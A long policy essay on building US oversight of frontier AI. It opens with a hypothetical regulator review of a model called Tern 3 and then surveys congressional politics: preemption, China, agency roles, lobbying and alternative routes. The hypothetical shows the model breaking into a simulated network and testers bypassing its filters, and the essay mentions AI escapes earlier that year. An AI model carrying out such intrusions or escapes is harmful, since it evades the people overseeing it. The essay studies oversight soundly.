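On day 1 Halden gives notice and supplies the model, its own test results and a list of incidents. It also argues that the law doesn't apply, because Tern 3 falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. With a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

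6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

The board's engineers ask about later training, in which Tern 3 practised tasks by trial and error. Halden had left this training out of its count. Including it adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. By day 5 the board has ruled that the law applies.

Testing takes until day 25. With its filters off, Tern 3 breaks into a simulated company network in 9 of 60 runs, while Halden recorded one success in 60. Halden objects that the testers left a password where the model could find it. According to the logs, Tern 3 did use the password in four of its nine successes, so a second team fixes the mistake and repeats the test. The model then succeeds in 6 of 60 runs. Halden accepts this number but denies that it crosses the legal limit of "substantial help to an attacker".

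METR and Anthropic had a similar disagreement this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. More testing does not always settle such disputes, because the threshold itself may be vague.

By day 38 the board has written its finding, which includes both interpretations. It also reports that its testers got past Tern 3's filters in nine hours, and puts the method in a secret annex. On day 44 the members vote to delay the release until Halden improves the filters and passes a new test. Halden appeals. A court reads the annex in private and asks whether the evidence supports the decision, but does not test the model itself.

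The board has to trust Halden at every stage:

| Stage | What the board takes on trust | What would reduce the need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Halden has listed every incident and supplied the model it plans to release | Penalties for omissions, and a copy on the board's own computers |
| Threshold check | The training figures are complete | Data-centre records |
| Tests | The filters are fully off, and Halden has explained how to get the model's best performance | Experienced testers, and access to Halden's own test tools |
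| Dispute | Halden's logs of its own tests are accurate | The right to repeat those tests |
| Finding | The details Halden wants removed are real trade secrets | A decision by the board, with court review |
| Decision | Halden will release the same version that passes | A digital fingerprint of the model file, and checks after release |
| Appeal | Halden will limit its own use of the model in the meantime | Usage records, or an evaluator on site |

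The deadline also favours Halden. The dispute took up about a week, and if the vote had slipped by two days, Halden could have released the model without a decision. The law should pause the deadline while a developer owes the board information. It would also need to limit these pauses, because a slow or hostile board could otherwise prolong the review by repeatedly asking for more information.

### Evaluators inside the company

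Government evaluators working inside Halden could answer several of these questions for themselves. They could see the training records as engineers created them, hear about incidents without waiting for a formal report, and check whether staff were still using Tern 3 during the appeal. They would still depend on Halden to give them access to the right systems and explain what they found there.

Even deep access would leave a regulator with some open questions, because developers don't always have the answers themselves. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report had several plausible interpretations, and METR notes that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about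 it.

Rotating on-site evaluators can help stop them from growing too close to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, limits how long they can stay at one site. An AI body could do the same, and have colleagues who work off site write the final findings. OpenAI's pilots include rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Government evaluators should have that right by law, so they can report a locked system or a cancelled interview.

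Evaluators can depend on a company for more than payment. METR takes no money from companies for its assessments, but it uses the access and free computing that they provide. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who depend on the company either financially or operationally. A legal right of entry would help government evaluators meet that standard better than METR can.

Public employees would also have a loyalty to the administration that employs them. A Commerce Department evaluator at Anthropic's offices would work for the department that forced the company's models offline in June. Engineers might speak less openly to that evaluator than to METR, and officials might want information unrelated to safety. Congress could limit what evaluators share with the rest of the government. It could also keep a private team like METR's alongside them, with its own right to publish,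 so that neither the company nor the White House controlled the only account of what was happening inside the company.

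## What stands in the way politically?

Congress has not created an oversight body because no bill has had enough votes, and President Trump opposes mandatory rules for AI. Members of both parties want outsiders to test frontier models, but they disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws, who should run the testing, and whether the testing would help China. Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that members of the same party also disagree with each other. Democrats won both chambers in November, but they will still need Republican votes, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

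### From the June draft to the September stall

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. Critics quickly focused on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The draft would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people use those models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

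Trahan is a Democrat, but a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked much of the draft but called its audits "aggressive" and worried about trade secrets. Within ten days, industry, civil society and labour groups had all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

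The sponsors narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That won over some critics but did not get the bill a vote. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the first, Energy and Commerce. Time was also short, as the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year on 21 July, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026).

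In the Senate, the main effort came from majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their bill would reportedly make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). On 10 September, Gold expected them to introduce it as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, the senators were arguing about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

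The talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and opposed a light-touch law. Anthropic may also have contributed to the stall. Sources told Punchbowl News that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because the company might have wanted either a stronger bill or a weaker one.

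Trump made agreement harder. In mid-September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported his better argument, that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The export controls on Anthropic in June showed that he was partly right, but none of those powers gives anyone the permanent job of testing models. Thune mildly disagreed with him, saying "Congress has a job to do."

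On 29 September Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, arguing that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and ignored the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also complained of haste, which was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

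The companies signed the Accord at the White House the same day. A reporter asked Trump why they should be trusted to regulate themselves, and he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

### After the midterms

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republicans to reach 67 votes, and two-thirds of the House.

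Democrats nevertheless plan bills on independent testing and developers' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could police AI companies. Committee chairs can also hold hearings, which a president cannot veto, and order executives to testify under oath.

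The new majority first argued about how to organise itself. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, and AI has become an issue in the contest. Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" and suggested a select committee, which the Senate sets up for a single subject. Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers and a revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Schumer's spokesperson replied that the senator had already spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). By 23 November, 16 senators had publicly backed Schumer and six had backed Van Hollen, while most had not taken a clear side.

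The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all appeared between November and 3 December. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so these are mainly drafts for the next one. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), from 4 December, likewise treats action on AI as a project for the new Democratic majority.

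The July version of the FRONTIER Act preempted some state law and had three Republican sponsors. The revision lets states keep stricter rules, and so far Trahan is its only sponsor. Dropping preemption may have lost the bill some of the Republican votes it would need.

### Should a federal law replace state laws?

Supporters of preemption point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If several states required different audits, the developer would have to meet the strictest version of every rule or withdraw from some states, which a new company could afford less easily than Google. In 2025, Cruz, Trump and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a pause on state AI rules. S&P Global (2025) cites an industry association's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. That figure covers state AI rules of every kind, so it is a poor estimate of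 the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the June draft turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The draft would have ended a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Federal rules would have absorbed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could have enforced them.

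States have also begun to build the auditing system that Congress is still discussing, California through a registration scheme for auditors and Illinois through an audit law. A federal law that overrode these state measures before its own auditors were licensed would reduce oversight, at least for a while.

Preemption without a strong federal standard has failed twice. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. That December, House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes that defeat to an alliance ranging from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Bernie Sanders.

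As a compromise, states could agree to accept a federal audit in place of their own wherever the two cover the same ground, while remaining free to require more. Companies would avoid most of the duplicate work, but a state could still surprise them with new rules. For some companies, preventing such surprises is probably the main attraction of preemption.

### Would oversight help China?

Cruz has said it would be catastrophic for China to win the AI race. After a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, he said all four witnesses thought European-style regulation would be disastrous for AI (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that developers can slow down if they want to, but that the country would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. An American regulator can delay only the companies it has authority over. If Chinese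 developers kept going, the most capable models might come from a country with less interest in American safety, and the United States would have given up its lead without becoming safer.

Testing is much less drastic than a moratorium, and Democrats who favour it mostly accept that there is a race with China. Warner made this case in September (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*). Hickenlooper wants to race China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are regulated (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

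How far a review would set developers back depends on what they may do during it. In Britain's cyber tests, downloadable models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If the American lead were the same, the 45 days in Warner's bill would equal between a fifth and two-fifths of it. But the delays would not add up from one model to the next if the developer could use each model for its own research while testers examined it. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, which would slow the research itself.

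Oversight could also protect the American lead. A rival that steals a model's weights doesn't need to train the model, so security standards for weights would serve both safety and competition. Companies already face delays, and a review with a fixed timetable might well do less damage than another surprise like June's export controls.

### Who would run it?

Each party has reason to fear the officials who would run the body. Republicans worry that a future Democratic administration would use safety rules to control what models may say or to protect favoured companies. Democrats would be giving Trump's Commerce Secretary the power to block models, soon after the department acted against Anthropic. *Slaughter* strengthens both fears by putting regulators under the president's control.

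Trahan says her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security agencies. Josh Hawley also wants "a little more process" around the tests that the administration already arranges informally.

Cruz blocked Warner's bill, saying he would prefer a role for "independent judges", which may point to a deal. Requiring a federal judge's approval for longer blocks would give Republicans a check on the regulator and Democrats a check on the president.

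Timing could make the fears easier to manage. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, its main powers would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Neither party knows who that will be. But the country would go another two years without full oversight, and an emergency power would start almost at once, under Trump.

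### Too many committees and departments

Van Hollen argues that AI touches the work of every standing Senate committee and that no single committee can handle it. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned about a rush to build AI that can improve itself (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same request (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

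The existing chairs have a good argument against a select committee, because their own committees have experienced staff and can send bills to the full Senate. A new committee would spend months hiring and would have only the powers the Senate gave it. Without the right to send bills to the floor, it would mostly hold hearings. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to act quickly.

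Hickenlooper's letter promotes a select committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Republicans would have little reason to join a panel with that purpose.

The proposals also give overlapping roles to different departments. Warner's bill and the three newest ones would give the job to Commerce. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose Energy, and pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Homeland Security Department order a model shut down. Trump's June order relies on the National Security Agency. Each choice makes some sense, because the nuclear scientists, the people who defend power grids and the codebreakers work in different agencies. But if Congress gave all four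 agencies a role, a developer could face four different sets of tests, and each regulator might assume that another had checked for the worst danger.

### What companies ask for and what they spend

The leading developers all say that they accept some federal role, but they want different things:

| Developer | What it or its chief executive has asked for | State laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compulsory federal evaluation without a power to block; an international forum to certify companies | Asked for preemption |
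| Anthropic | A federal agency that can block releases | Opposed the ten-year moratorium |
| Google | A standards body that industry funds and government supervises | Asked for preemption |
| Meta | A light touch from whoever runs a new regulator | Asked for preemption |

These positions come partly from submissions to the White House in early 2025. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in theirs, and that Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" without explicitly asking for preemption. In June 2026 Altman went to Capitol Hill to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight, and AI companies hoped that Trump's new order would strengthen the case for a federal law (Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*).

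AI companies and their investors spend large sums on politics. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, against roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million that year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies can fairly say that lobbying is legal, that they know the technology, and that their critics lobby too.

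The main target of the fund Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's frontier safety law and was running for Congress. The fund planned to spend "many millions" on advertisements against him, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Such a campaign can also influence other legislators, who can see what happens to a colleague who writes a strict law.

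Industry spending has not always worked. In 2025 American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, spent at least $1 million on advertising for the moratorium on state AI laws, which then lost 99–1. Lobbyists probably do better on details few voters notice, such as who chooses an auditor.

Campaigners for stricter rules set out their own terms in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026). Twenty organisations signed it, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. So did Bores and four other people. They asked for three things as a minimum:

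1. Government, and not the companies, sets binding safety standards.
2. Independent evaluation is compulsory and covers models before developers use them internally or release them.
3. Federal law sets a floor, and states can go further.

The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three. The FRONTIER Act fails the first even in its revised form, because it sets no binding federal standards. But Public Knowledge, one of the signatories, has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement on Capitol Releases, so some of these red lines are probably negotiable. Preemption looks like the hardest to negotiate, since ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state even before the June draft came out.

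### Waiting for a disaster

The argument for waiting is serious because nobody yet knows which dangers will matter most. A law based on guesses may burden harmless models and miss harmful ones, and a mistaken law can last for decades. Cruz says Congress must not legislate on AI hastily.

However, waiting may only delay a rushed decision. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said the Senate should return from its election break if an AI catastrophe occurred. Legislators would then have days to settle questions they had failed to settle in months. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubts that Congress will act in time and imagines that in ten years "the house is on fire" (Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*).

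A disaster can get a stalled bill passed, as happened with drug regulation. Reformers first proposed stronger federal drug controls in 1933, but Congress did not pass them. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress could act fairly quickly because the bill had already been debated for years.

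The AI bills could be useful in the same way even if none of them passes soon. But some AI accidents might be much larger than that poisoning, or impossible to reverse. The warning also has to be hard to ignore. This summer's escapes led to hearings, letters and the Accord, but the Senate talks still collapsed.

### Routes that need less agreement

Some useful steps need fewer votes or avoid Trump's veto:

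| Route | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Select or joint committee | The Senate, or both chambers | No technical staff at first |
| Commission of inquiry | Congress and usually the president | Gives advice only |
| Revived OTA | Congress and the president, through a budget bill | Cannot regulate anyone |
| Law for CAISSI | Congress and the president | The president still controls it |
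| Conditions on federal purchases | The president, or Congress through a spending bill | Binds only companies that want the contracts |
| State law | One legislature and usually its governor | Congress can override it |

A commission of inquiry requires the least political agreement, because its supporters only have to agree on the questions. A bipartisan Senate bill already proposes a commission on AI ethics to advise Congress, according to News From The States, though some experts think it falls short. Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would go further, and its board, split evenly between the parties, would prevent Democrats from taking it over even if they controlled both chambers of Congress. Democrats would need to find the money for it, and a president could stop the revival only by vetoing a whole spending bill.

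A law for CAISSI would need Trump's signature, which he might give. The commitment he signed with the companies on 29 September says "it may make sense to codify these steps". Congress could start with a budget, a duty to publish results and a ban on secret changes to findings. Preemption and the power to block models could wait. Congress could attach the first measures to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days.

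Purchasing conditions could work without a regulator. Federal agencies might refuse to buy any frontier model that an assigned outside evaluator had not tested. A company could give up those sales, but it might lose others if banks and hospitals copied the requirement. But an administration could also add conditions unrelated to safety, such as political ones, and a company that wanted the contract would have little choice but to accept them.

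States can act without the federal government, and a president cannot dismiss their officials. California's audit requirements could benefit people in other states, who use the same models. Several states could share a testing staff, much as state insurance regulators pool information and expertise through a national association. If the group included both Republican-led and Democratic-led states, it would come closer to bipartisan oversight than a Commerce Department office does. But its testers would lack the federal government's classified intelligence about threats, and companies would have one more reason to ask Congress to preempt state AI laws.
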